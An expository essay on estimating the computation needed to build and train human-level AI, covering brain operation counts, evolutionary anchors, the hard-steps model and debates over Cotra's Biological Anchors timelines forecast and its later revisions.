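Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10% likely that the task requires more than 10^21. He warns that he isn't a neuroscientist and that his choice of experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures. He also assumes enough memory and fast enough access to it, though these can be serious constraints. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every step.

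These figures cover running the finished system. Training it can take far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP on one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

### An upper bound, a lower bound or neither

The brain is a working example, so a correct count of its operations would be an upper bound on what the best possible program needs. But a correct count is hard to get. Carlsmith compares the task to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge across the river is made of steel. The builder has to work out how many bricks would do the same job, and a better design might still need far fewer.

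If the conversion from cells to FLOP/s leaves out something the brain relies on, the figure is too low to be an upper bound. Carlsmith is a little over 50% confident that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough and over 90% confident that 10^21 is, so guarding against this error raises his figure by a factor of a million. Moravec's vision programs establish an upper bound on the computation needed to detect edges, but multiplying it by 100,000 to cover the whole brain establishes neither an upper nor a lower bound.

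Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, is confident that a mind at least as capable as a human's could run on fewer operations than the brain usefully performs. One of his reasons is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person perceives in half a second must take no more than about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by using huge numbers of cells at once. A fast serial computer can do a thousand parallel operations one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't in general do a thousand steps at once when each depends on the one before.

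The difference can be large. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes about twenty comparisons if they can be made one after another, halving the list each time, but a million if they must all be made at once. If many of the brain's tasks resemble this one, a faster machine could avoid most of the operations. But adding up a million numbers takes 999,999 additions either way, and nobody knows which example more of cognition resembles.

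Yudkowsky's other main reason is that neurons are noisy. A precise machine needs little computation to imitate an imprecise one, while neurons need a great deal of redundancy to do exact work, such as adding two 16-bit numbers. He also notes that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. That makes the limit method's upper bound look very loose, but it doesn't directly show that the brain performs unnecessary operations, since it could use excess energy on operations that are all necessary.

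The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave Carlsmith a reason to expect smaller savings. He thought that for at least some human tasks, the brain's methods would be close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. A machine that had to match people at everything would then need nearly as many operations as the brain, even if it needed far fewer for most tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. If it is true, the count of the brain's operations is close to a lower bound for full AGI, but not for a machine that does only some human work.

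Yudkowsky's argument also assumes a builder who understands how minds work. He thinks the computing needed to build an AI depends on how much its builders understand, and that almost nothing is known about that relationship. So even if he is right about the best possible program, the first successful one could need more computing than the brain.

The opposite worry is that the brain depends on biological detail that the simple counts leave out. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants put the necessary level of detail between networks of spiking neurons, which would take about 10^18 FLOP/s to simulate, and the chemistry inside cells, which would take about 10^25. Most of them were interested in copying brains, which sets a stricter standard than matching behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates run as high as 10^43 FLOP/s for simulating the random behaviour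 of single molecules.

Some experts reply that neurons receive and send too little information for anything very complicated to happen inside them. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but incomplete, because a short input can require a lot of computation. For example, splitting one number of about 800 bits into its two prime factors took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core. Neurons probably don't factor large numbers, but we can't tell how much computation they do just by counting the bits that go in and out.

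Simple code may also be able to replace some of the detail, as Byrnes argued about the rhythm circuit in crabs and lobsters. Locusts jump away from approaching objects with the help of a neuron whose intricate electrical behaviour seems to carry out logarithms, multiplication and addition, which a computer can do directly. But a programmer can make this substitution only after somebody has worked out what the neuron computes, and nobody has done that for most circuits in the brain. Better instruments may not be enough to make it possible. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor in which they could observe and change everything. They found interesting patterns but could not recover how the chip processes information.

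## Evolution as a limit on the cost of the search

Neither the genome's length nor the brain's operation count shows how much work it takes to find a design for a brain. Natural selection found one without understanding brains or aiming at intelligence, and Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, among others, have inferred that people should be able to find one too. A search as good as evolution, given as much work, should find a design at least as good.

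*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) distinguishes two versions of this argument. The first is that evolution's success is evidence that human-level intelligence isn't very hard to produce, so engineers should be able to produce it by whatever method suits them. The second is that engineers could repeat evolution with a genetic algorithm, a program that makes random changes to candidate designs, keeps the ones that do best and starts again. Only the second version gives an estimate of the computation required. The first needs a reason from outside biology to believe that engineers can solve what evolution solved, and a strong enough reason would make the evolutionary argument unnecessary.

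### Adding up the work of nervous systems

Evolution can't have searched by brute force. The computer scientist Eric Baum estimated that roughly 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have ever lived. With 10^40 blind trials, a search could find a particular string of at most about 133 bits. An engineer who repeats evolution would keep partial successes, as natural selection did, but each trial would take a lot of computation because testing a brain means running it.

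Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written for Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation all those brains performed. (TAI is transformative AI, which she associates with a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.) She dated the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the animals, she used nematodes, tiny worms that number between 10^20 and 10^22. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. The total is

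10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

Worms account for most of the sum because there are so many of them. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and for most of evolutionary history there were no people. Cotra says she did not investigate these inputs very thoroughly. She also leaves out the period before true neurons evolved, and acknowledges that for the simplest early animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

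Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, and multiplied the total by ten to cover all other animals. They estimated that simulating a billion years of these neurons in one year would require a computer running at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, since their least demanding neuron model, at about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, gives 10^34. Multiplying the corrected range by the number of seconds in a year gives a total that can be compared with Cotra's.

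| | Cotra | Shulman and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | 10^21 worm-sized animals | 10^25 neurons |
| Computation for each | 10^4 FLOP/s | 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s |
| Duration | 10^16 seconds | 3 × 10^16 seconds |
| Total | 10^41 FLOP | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP |

The range spans ten orders of magnitude entirely because the neuron models differ in their level of detail, which was also the main uncertainty in counting the brain's operations. Cotra's total is near the bottom of the range because she assumes only about 33 FLOP/s for each of a worm's 302 neurons.

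Both totals were far beyond any computer of the time. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10^16 FLOP/s, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century of growth at that rate would bring the supercomputer's speed to about 10^31 FLOP/s, which is still short of 10^34 FLOP/s.

An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection often works against intelligence, because a better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will soon be eaten has little time to benefit from learning. Much selection also acts on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites. Lethal mutations keep recurring in nature, but a programmer could stop testing them. Shulman and Bostrom think such savings could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good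 way to narrow the range. They doubt that the savings would make the genetic-algorithm version of the argument work.

Cotra is more confident that the total is an upper bound. She gives about a 90% probability that roughly this much computation, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. One of her reasons is AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, which all the animals in her estimate would together perform in a hundredth of a second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals, but it seems more capable. The comparison is a little generous to AlphaStar, which only has to play one game, but only a very large correction would reverse the result.

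### The missing environment

Neurons respond to what happens around them, so anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate the surroundings too. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that the total of 10^41 omits this computation. A program that learns Go by playing has to simulate the board as well as run its own network. The board takes almost no computation, but a world in which intelligence could evolve might take a great deal.

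Sempere does not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. His examples range from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a planet with a realistic atmosphere. He mentions a supercomputer of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s built only to model the weather and climate. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed his post, observed that the environment would make no difference to so rough an estimate if it took a tenth as much computation as the neurons, but would ruin the estimate if it took 10^10 times as much.

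Giving the environment as much computation as the neurons would only double the total. The environment's share would be 10^25 FLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^10 for each square metre of the earth's surface, which is enough to run a separate copy of Minecraft for every plot five metres across. The weather computer runs at a tiny fraction of that speed, but a weather model divides the air into blocks a kilometre or more across, which is too coarse to represent the grains of soil a nematode lives among. Divided equally among 10^21 worms, 10^25 FLOP/s leaves each one 10^4 FLOP/s for its body and everything it touches, which seems much too little for realistic physics.

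Cotra expects environments to take substantially less computation to run than the systems trained in them. Shulman and Bostrom also think that nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. Engineers could design an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning, and they could test each candidate with far fewer operations than simulating its whole life would take. This is plausible, and AI systems have learned a lot in very simple worlds. But relying on such an environment weakens the claim that 10^41 FLOP is an upper bound, because evolution shows only that a search can produce intelligence in the environment that evolution had. Substituting a simpler environment requires judging which features of nature mattered, and that takes some of the knowledge of intelligence that the estimate was supposed to do without.

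### Whether evolution was lucky

Both versions of the argument assume that evolution was reasonably likely to produce human intelligence. The fact that it did so on Earth is weak evidence for this, because of a selection effect. Even if intelligence arises on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, any beings who wonder how likely it was to evolve will live on a planet where it did, just as they would if it arose on nearly all of them.

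Luck of this kind would increase the estimated computation needed for the search. If evolution succeeds on one planet in a million, someone repeating it should expect to simulate about a million planets, which raises the estimate from 10^41 FLOP to 10^47. The estimates from the genome and from the brain's operations would stay the same, because evolving by a fluke rather than by a reliable process does not change the length of a brain's genome or the energy the brain needs.

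How much we can infer from our own existence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules for making this inference. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), each observer reasons as if randomly selected from some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

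They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. A woman in one of the rooms learns that her number is ten or lower. Under SSA, she starts with even odds. A number that low is certain given heads but has a 1% chance given tails, so she now thinks heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under SIA, she starts out favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that her number is low then leaves her with even odds.

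Under SSA, if the reference class is all intelligent beings that evolved, our existence does not help distinguish easy evolution from hard evolution, because in both cases every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. By contrast, SIA multiplies the odds of easy evolution by about 10^1000, because there are about that many times more planets with observers like us if intelligence evolves easily. Other evidence favouring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference.

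SIA rules out extreme difficulty in evolving intelligence, but it does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable. Humans appeared late in Earth's history and see no sign of alien civilisations, which would be odd if intelligence arose quickly everywhere. Many people will find it suspicious that SIA settles a question in biology almost without looking at any biology. It also implies that anyone who gives a nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that we live in one. People who reject SIA for such reasons need evidence about this difficulty that the selection effect could not have produced.

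### Crows and octopuses

The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors acquired whatever intelligence requires, but not that other animals did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube.

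Shulman and Bostrom take such cases as good evidence that evolution can get from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck. Shulman's slides on the same subject give two other possibilities. Human intelligence may have been a very hard step from the level of a crow or chimpanzee, or the luck may have come earlier, in a common ancestor whose nervous system happened to be easy to extend. Eyes show how the second could happen. They evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

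The fact that no other species has reached human-level intelligence is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from doing so. Humans may have done this by taking over the niche and helping to exterminate their closest relatives. Crow intelligence also may not be the kind that can develop into human-level intelligence, just as nobody can turn a chess program that beats every human into a general intelligence by improving its chess.

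### The timing of evolution

The physicist Brandon Carter argued that how late we evolved suggests that intelligence is rare. Earth took over four billion years to produce it and may stay habitable for only about another billion. Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should be close to the time a planet stays habitable, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, most civilisations would arise early, but ours arose late. So it is probably much longer, and most planets like Earth become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

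The same reasoning limits how many lucky events there can have been. In Carter's model a "hard step" is one that would take longer, on average, than the planet's whole habitable period. If each step has a constant small chance of happening in any year, the chance of completing *n* of them in order within a time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. The difficulty of the steps affects only the constant of proportionality, which cancels out when we consider only the planets that succeed. Of those planets, the fraction that finish by time *t* in a habitable period of length *T* is

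(*t*/*T*)^*n*.

If Earth has used 4.4 billion of 5.5 billion available years, the chance of our arriving this early with seven hard steps is 0.8^7, or 21%, the figure the economist Robin Hanson calculated. Our arrival would be a little early but not surprising. With twenty steps the chance falls to about 1%, and with a hundred it is about two in ten billion. So the selection effect can't have sped up our evolution through hundreds of separate strokes of luck.

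Hanson compares the steps to locks that a thief must pick by trial and error within an hour. If one lock takes ten hours on average and another a hundred, the thief will almost always fail. But when he succeeds, both locks will have taken about the same time, because neither can have taken more than an hour. The timing therefore limits the number of hard steps but gives almost no information about how hard each one was. A single step with a chance of one in 10^1000 fits Earth's history as well as one with a chance of one in a hundred.

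Hard steps should also be spread fairly evenly over the past. The last of seven might have come shortly before humans, but the chance that another also fell within the 6 million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees is less than 1%. This is mildly encouraging for AI designers, because it makes more than one very improbable step between a chimpanzee-like brain and ours unlikely. However, the model may not reveal dead ends. If nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first kind to appear shuts out the rest and usually can't be extended, most planets will never produce human-like intelligence, and the timing of steps on Earth won't show this.

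*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills et al., 2025) questions whether there were any hard steps. It proposes that the main transitions had to wait for Earth's surface to become suitable, for example by gaining enough oxygen, and then happened without great luck. An innovation that seems to have evolved only once may have evolved several times in lineages that died out, or the first organisms to have it may have prevented others from evolving it. This proposal undermines Carter's starting point, because slow changes to the planet would link the time evolution takes to the time for which the planet is habitable. If the proposal is right, our late arrival is no longer evidence that intelligence is rare. But the timing would no longer limit the number of lucky steps either, because the formula assumes that chance alone set the pace. The model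 shows only that Earth's history is compatible with easy evolution.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the assumption that evolution was not very lucky, and that SSA gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. The support is strongest for the period after nervous systems appeared, which is probably the period that matters most to someone building an AI.

### The conjecture that the search is intractable

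*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post by a writer using the name Squark, defends the view that evolution was lucky. Squark treats designing an AGI as a search for the program that scores highest on some measure of intelligence, and conjectures that the work grows exponentially with the length of the program. Squark bases this on a resemblance to NP-complete problems, which have no known method that is fast in the worst case. A fast method for one of them would solve them all. An AGI would likewise be a tool for solving every other problem, and Squark suspects that mathematics rules out finding such a tool with little computation. If so, evolution could not have succeeded with its limited resources without luck.

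To fit this to the fossil record, Squark divides human intelligence into two parts. In this account, a hard part appeared by chance in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, and natural selection then quickly improved an easy part that worked with it.

Several commenters objected that NP-complete problems are hard only in the worst case. Nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest route through hundreds of cities for every possible map, but companies routinely use programs that find good routes. An AGI likewise only has to be good enough. Squark replied that the theory of hard problems also covers approximate solutions and typical cases, but agreed that human-level AGI could be feasible even if the conjecture is true. Whether the search is feasible depends on how fast the work grows with the length of the program, and the post doesn't give a rate. If the work doubled with every million bits, a program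 as long as the human genome would take over 6,000 doublings, too many for anyone ever to find it. If it doubled with every hundred million bits, 62 doublings would be enough, or about 5 × 10^18 times the starting amount of work.

Other comments concern where the supposed lucky step occurred. Dolphins, octopuses and some birds are clever but not closely related to us, which leaves only a narrow range for the hard step. One commenter noted that computers were already better than people at chess and at scheduling deliveries, which chimpanzees can't do at all, but worse than wolves at crossing rough country. This suggests that the difficult abilities are the older ones that many animals share. Squark later called the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified", and was more confident that there had been a hard step than that it came between chimpanzees and humans.

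Another commenter pointed out that however lucky evolution was, fertilised eggs now reliably grow into intelligent people, so researchers could study that process and copy it. Squark similarly concluded that if nobody can find a new design, people can still reverse-engineer the one that evolution found.

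## The Biological Anchors forecast of 2020

In her report, Cotra estimated when transformative AI might arrive. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train, so she made six estimates, each starting from a biological quantity, and gave each one a probability. The largest, 10^41 FLOP, is the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. She then estimated when an AI project would be able to afford the required computation. People now call the method Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors.

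*Grokking bioanchors*, a visual guide by the research institute Epoch AI, explains that the method treats computing power as a key bottleneck in AI progress. If that is right, a forecaster doesn't need to know how a mind works, only how much computing power it takes to train one and when someone will have that much.

### Six guesses at the cost of training

Three of the guesses concern neural networks like those of 2020, but much larger. For these, Cotra calculated

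training computation = *F* × *H* × *N*.

*F* is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the model's equivalent of one second for a person. *H* is the "effective horizon length", roughly the number of subjective seconds of experience the model needs before it receives feedback on its performance. *N* is the total number of such stretches the model needs.

She set *F* at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure of 10^15 for the brain, because the designs of 2020 seemed less refined than the brain's. *N* depends on the number of parameters, the values that are adjusted during training. At a ratio of FLOP/s to parameters typical of existing networks, a model with this *F* would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, a little below her figure for the brain's synapses. Experiments with neural networks suggested that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many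 examples.

*H* was her biggest uncertainty. A model that answers customers' phone calls can learn from feedback within minutes, and can learn much of its English from one word to the next. A model that has to master a new profession might work for subjective months before anyone could tell how well it was learning. Evolution may have selected people for that kind of learning over generations that lasted years, and a builder might have to do something similar. Cotra considered every value from one second to several years plausible. She split the range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year. Her median for short horizons works out as

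10^16 FLOP per second × 32 seconds × 3 × 10^13 stretches ≈ 10^31 FLOP.

The Lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, this is 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar. Cotra multiplied it by about a thousand, partly because machines are trained on far more experience than people get. The language model GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on ten thousand lifetimes of play. She also thought that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI and profited greatly from it. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of anything up to 10^27, which raised the anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28.

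The Genome anchor assumes a long horizon but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. Mice have genomes about as long as ours, and she estimated that if genome length set the cost of training a fast learner, a model that picks up new video games as quickly as a person would have cost about $2 million to train in 2020. Researchers had tried to build such models and failed.

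| Anchor | Starting point | Median training cost (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | brain-sized network, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | brain-sized computation, genome-sized set of parameters | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
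| Neural network, long horizon | feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more computation than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgements. She thought someone could defend 25% for the last row, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

Biology supplies only some of these numbers. The rule for how many examples a network needs comes from experiments in computer science, and the horizon length depends on how much of human ability has to be learned from long experience. One of her illustrations shows how widely the horizon length can vary. Suppose a trainer divides the examples among ten timescales, from one second to 32 years, each ten times as long as the one before. At each timescale, the trainer uses a fixed share of the examples that remain. With a share of 80%,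 the average horizon is 15 minutes, but with a share of 20% it is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. Nobody knew which share was closer to the truth, and knowing the brain's operation count doesn't help to choose between them.

Cotra had reasons to hope for shorter horizons. Trainers can reward an action immediately when they judge that it will help later, much as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth. OpenAI trained its program for the video game Dota with a horizon of only about two minutes, but the program learned to beat people at games lasting about twenty minutes because its quick reactions in combat made up for mediocre strategy.

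### From computation to a year

Cotra turned these estimates into dates by projecting that AI projects would spend more, that chips would get cheaper and that better algorithms would get more out of each FLOP. She multiplied the three trends to get the growth of effective compute, which gave her the probability, for each year, that the available compute would be enough. She assumed that if none of the anchors was high enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

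Ajeya Cotra's best guess gave about a 46% chance that the required computation would be affordable by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares her assumptions with those of a forecasting tournament. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on her report by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

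Cotra also ran the model with assumptions she considered conservative and aggressive. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive one. For 2100, the probabilities were 60%, 80% and 90%. The model's near-term forecasts therefore depended mostly on the user's assumptions, although all three versions made transformative AI this century more likely than not.

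### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that no forecast of this kind can work, whichever biological quantity it starts from. He wrote it mostly as an imaginary dialogue. He invented the arguments of the speakers he calls Moravec and OpenPhil, and only the character with his own name speaks for him.

In his view, the date of AGI depends on three factors, and ignorance of any one of them is enough to make an estimate of the date unreliable. The first is available computing power, which grows over time at a rate people can graph. The second is knowledge of cognition and algorithms, which also grows but is much harder to measure. The third is a function that gives the computing power needed to build an AGI at each level of knowledge, and he thinks people know almost nothing about it.

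If the computing available rises each year while the computing needed for AGI falls, AGI becomes possible when the two lines cross on a graph. A forecaster who knows only the rising line can't tell whether they will cross in five years or in fifty. Yudkowsky makes the point with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even someone certain of this law couldn't date the end of the world without knowing the current minimum.

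Yudkowsky doesn't think biology can show how the amount of computation needed for AGI falls over time, because engineers use computation so differently from brains or evolution. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know something about how brains and chips use energy. He thinks that if they knew as much about how brains and future AGIs use computation, they would find comparing the amounts of computation just as useless.

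The analogy is a good objection to treating the brain's operation count as a target without further argument. Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy leader, replied that he would take an estimate based on power consumption seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, had roughly matched insects' abilities when it used about as much power as they do, and was only now approaching the power of a human brain. He thought computation was related to ability in roughly this way. His claim is about experience with AI systems, so the biological comparison needs support from outside biology.

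Yudkowsky also denies that the line falls smoothly. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the outputs of 107 models. Its makers did not train one much larger model because there was then no standard way to turn a lot of extra computing into better results. In 1988 Moravec had no reason to expect that training an AI would one day take vastly more computation than running it. A forecaster in either year would have had to foresee a change in method to know which quantity to estimate.

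Yudkowsky objects to assuming a constant rate of algorithmic progress by applying it to the past. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, they should have made AI about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone with the methods of 2006 and fifty times as much computing should then have been able to reproduce any achievement of 2021. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, so that much extra computing would not have been enough. This is a good objection to using one rate across a change of method. Cotra had tried to allow for such changes by distinguishing steady improvement from breakthroughs that could make a previously infeasible model feasible, but she had no trend from which to predict when a breakthrough would come.

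Yudkowsky does think people can predict the direction of change. Knowledge mostly accumulates, so the computation needed to build an AGI by the most efficient known method will keep falling. To people who insist on using biology, he suggests a scale that runs from the computation needed to repeat evolution down to the computation needed to run a single brain. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have known no better way to get an AGI than to evolve one. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small corrections, lowered the estimate by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expects later discoveries to lower it further. He doesn't think this scale gives a date either.

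Yudkowsky is less convincing on the history of such forecasts. His fictional Moravec predicts strong AI around 2010, but the real Moravec expected only the necessary hardware by then. Yudkowsky also cites a law, named after Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Karnofsky looked at collected forecasts and did not think they followed the law closely. If AGI arrives within the next few decades, many of the people who predicted it a few decades ahead will have been roughly right.

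### A bound on the date

Cotra's estimate may be more secure if it is read only as a latest plausible date. Karnofsky made this case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* and defended it in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Cotra's model estimates when somebody will be able to afford one expensive route to transformative AI. If that route works, somebody will probably have taken it or a cheaper one by the time it is affordable. If somebody discovered a better method, transformative AI could arrive earlier, but the bound would still hold.

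This answers much of Yudkowsky's objection, because a forecaster who only wants an upper bound doesn't have to know which method will come first. But Karnofsky calls the bound soft, because nobody has trained a transformative AI by any of Cotra's methods, whereas the driver from Leeds to Bristol had shown that the route works.

Yudkowsky replied that the estimate isn't even a soft upper bound. The calculation assumes that a network of this kind would reach human intelligence if given enough computation, which he thought was probably false. He suspected that the exact GPT design, enlarged to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky agreed that the exact design might fail, but thought that something not too different would probably succeed with decades of further work on methods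 and training environments.

Later models went well beyond GPT-4, which is evidence for Karnofsky. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's guess outright, because developers changed their methods and nobody has trained a network as large as the one Cotra described. But anyone who expected in 2021 that large language models would soon level off was badly wrong.

In the dialogue, the OpenPhil character points out a tension in Yudkowsky's position: if the compute-heavy method would work, the compute it needs is an upper bound, but if it wouldn't, nobody can be sure that the estimate is too high. Yudkowsky's character concedes that this objection has some merit, but maintains that the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive. He expects it sooner than the report's median because of his own view of AI, which doesn't depend on that estimate.

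The bound could also fail if something other than computing runs short. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that good training data and environments might be scarcer than chips. GPT-3 could learn from the large supply of existing text, but nobody knew what data would teach a machine everything a person can do. Another commenter answered that money can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computing for one training run could, for a tenth as much, pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to produce it. Such a team could produce translations or labelled video, but it is less clear that it would know what to produce for abilities that nobody understands. Part of the original uncertainty may therefore remain, as uncertainty about what data is needed.

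Cotra expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, around 2025, because data, safety testing and regulation could cause delays. She expected it to underestimate the chance in the long term, around 2075, because somebody would probably have found another route by then. After weighing these errors informally, she treated the results as a rough central estimate. The report therefore offered a median as well as a bound, and the median, unlike the bound, depended on a judgement about how quickly better methods would appear.

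### How the growth assumptions turned out

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated model that allowed AI systems to speed up AI research, and his median was 2043. In 2025 John Crox graded Davidson's assumptions against estimates from Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) also applied the grades to Cotra's report, because the two models had made similar assumptions.

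According to Alexander, effective compute in the models grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, while Epoch's figures imply a factor of 10.7. The models' figure includes a factor of 1.3 for algorithms, which leaves about 2.8 for spending and chips. Epoch's figure is the product of 3.6 for raw computing and 3.0 for algorithms, allowing for rounding. Raw computing alone therefore grew as fast as the combined growth from raw computing and algorithms projected in the models.

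Alexander estimates that AGI would need about twelve orders of magnitude more computation than the training runs of 2020. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, that gives 10^35 FLOP, close to the medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, reaching that level takes 12 / log₁₀ *g* years.

| Growth factors used | Effective compute per year | Years to cross | Year reached from 2020 |
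|---|---|---|---|
| Both as assumed | 2.8 × 1.3 = 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Raw computing corrected | 3.6 × 1.3 = 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8 × 3.0 = 8.4 | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Crox reran Davidson's full model with Epoch's numbers and got 2030, which is close to the result in the last row.

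The date in the first row is ten years earlier than the 2052 median in Cotra's report. If effective compute had grown by a factor of 3.6 a year until 2052, it would have increased by almost eighteen orders of magnitude, enough to reach the median of the Evolution anchor, and the model would have given much more than a 50% chance by that date. Her growth rates must therefore have fallen in later years, so the table can't reproduce her forecast and shows only how changing the early growth rate affects the date.

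The last row may also be too early, because growth at the observed rate may not continue. Growth of 3.6 times a year for twelve years would increase raw computing several millionfold. AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP cost around $1 million, so at that price the final training run would cost trillions of dollars. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost, but it would still be enormous.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation researchers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, a reduction by a factor of about 1.7 each year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could aim directly at a fixed benchmark but nobody could yet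 measure progress towards a transformative model.

If she had left the paper's rate unchanged, the crossing would have taken about 18 years, so her downward adjustment explains less than half of the nine years that the algorithmic error adds in the table. Most of the rest comes from the paper's own rate, which was also well below Epoch's. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for image classification, while frontier systems still had a lot of room to improve.

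The figure of 3.0 isn't a firm measurement either. Epoch's numbers combine data from 2020 to 2025 with projections of what companies plan to do, so not all of the 10.7 is observed. Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates a factor of about 4 a year from successive versions of the Qwen language models, but it uses very few data points, which range from about 1 to 10. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a factor of 60 a year for "catch-up" progress, the reduction in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do.

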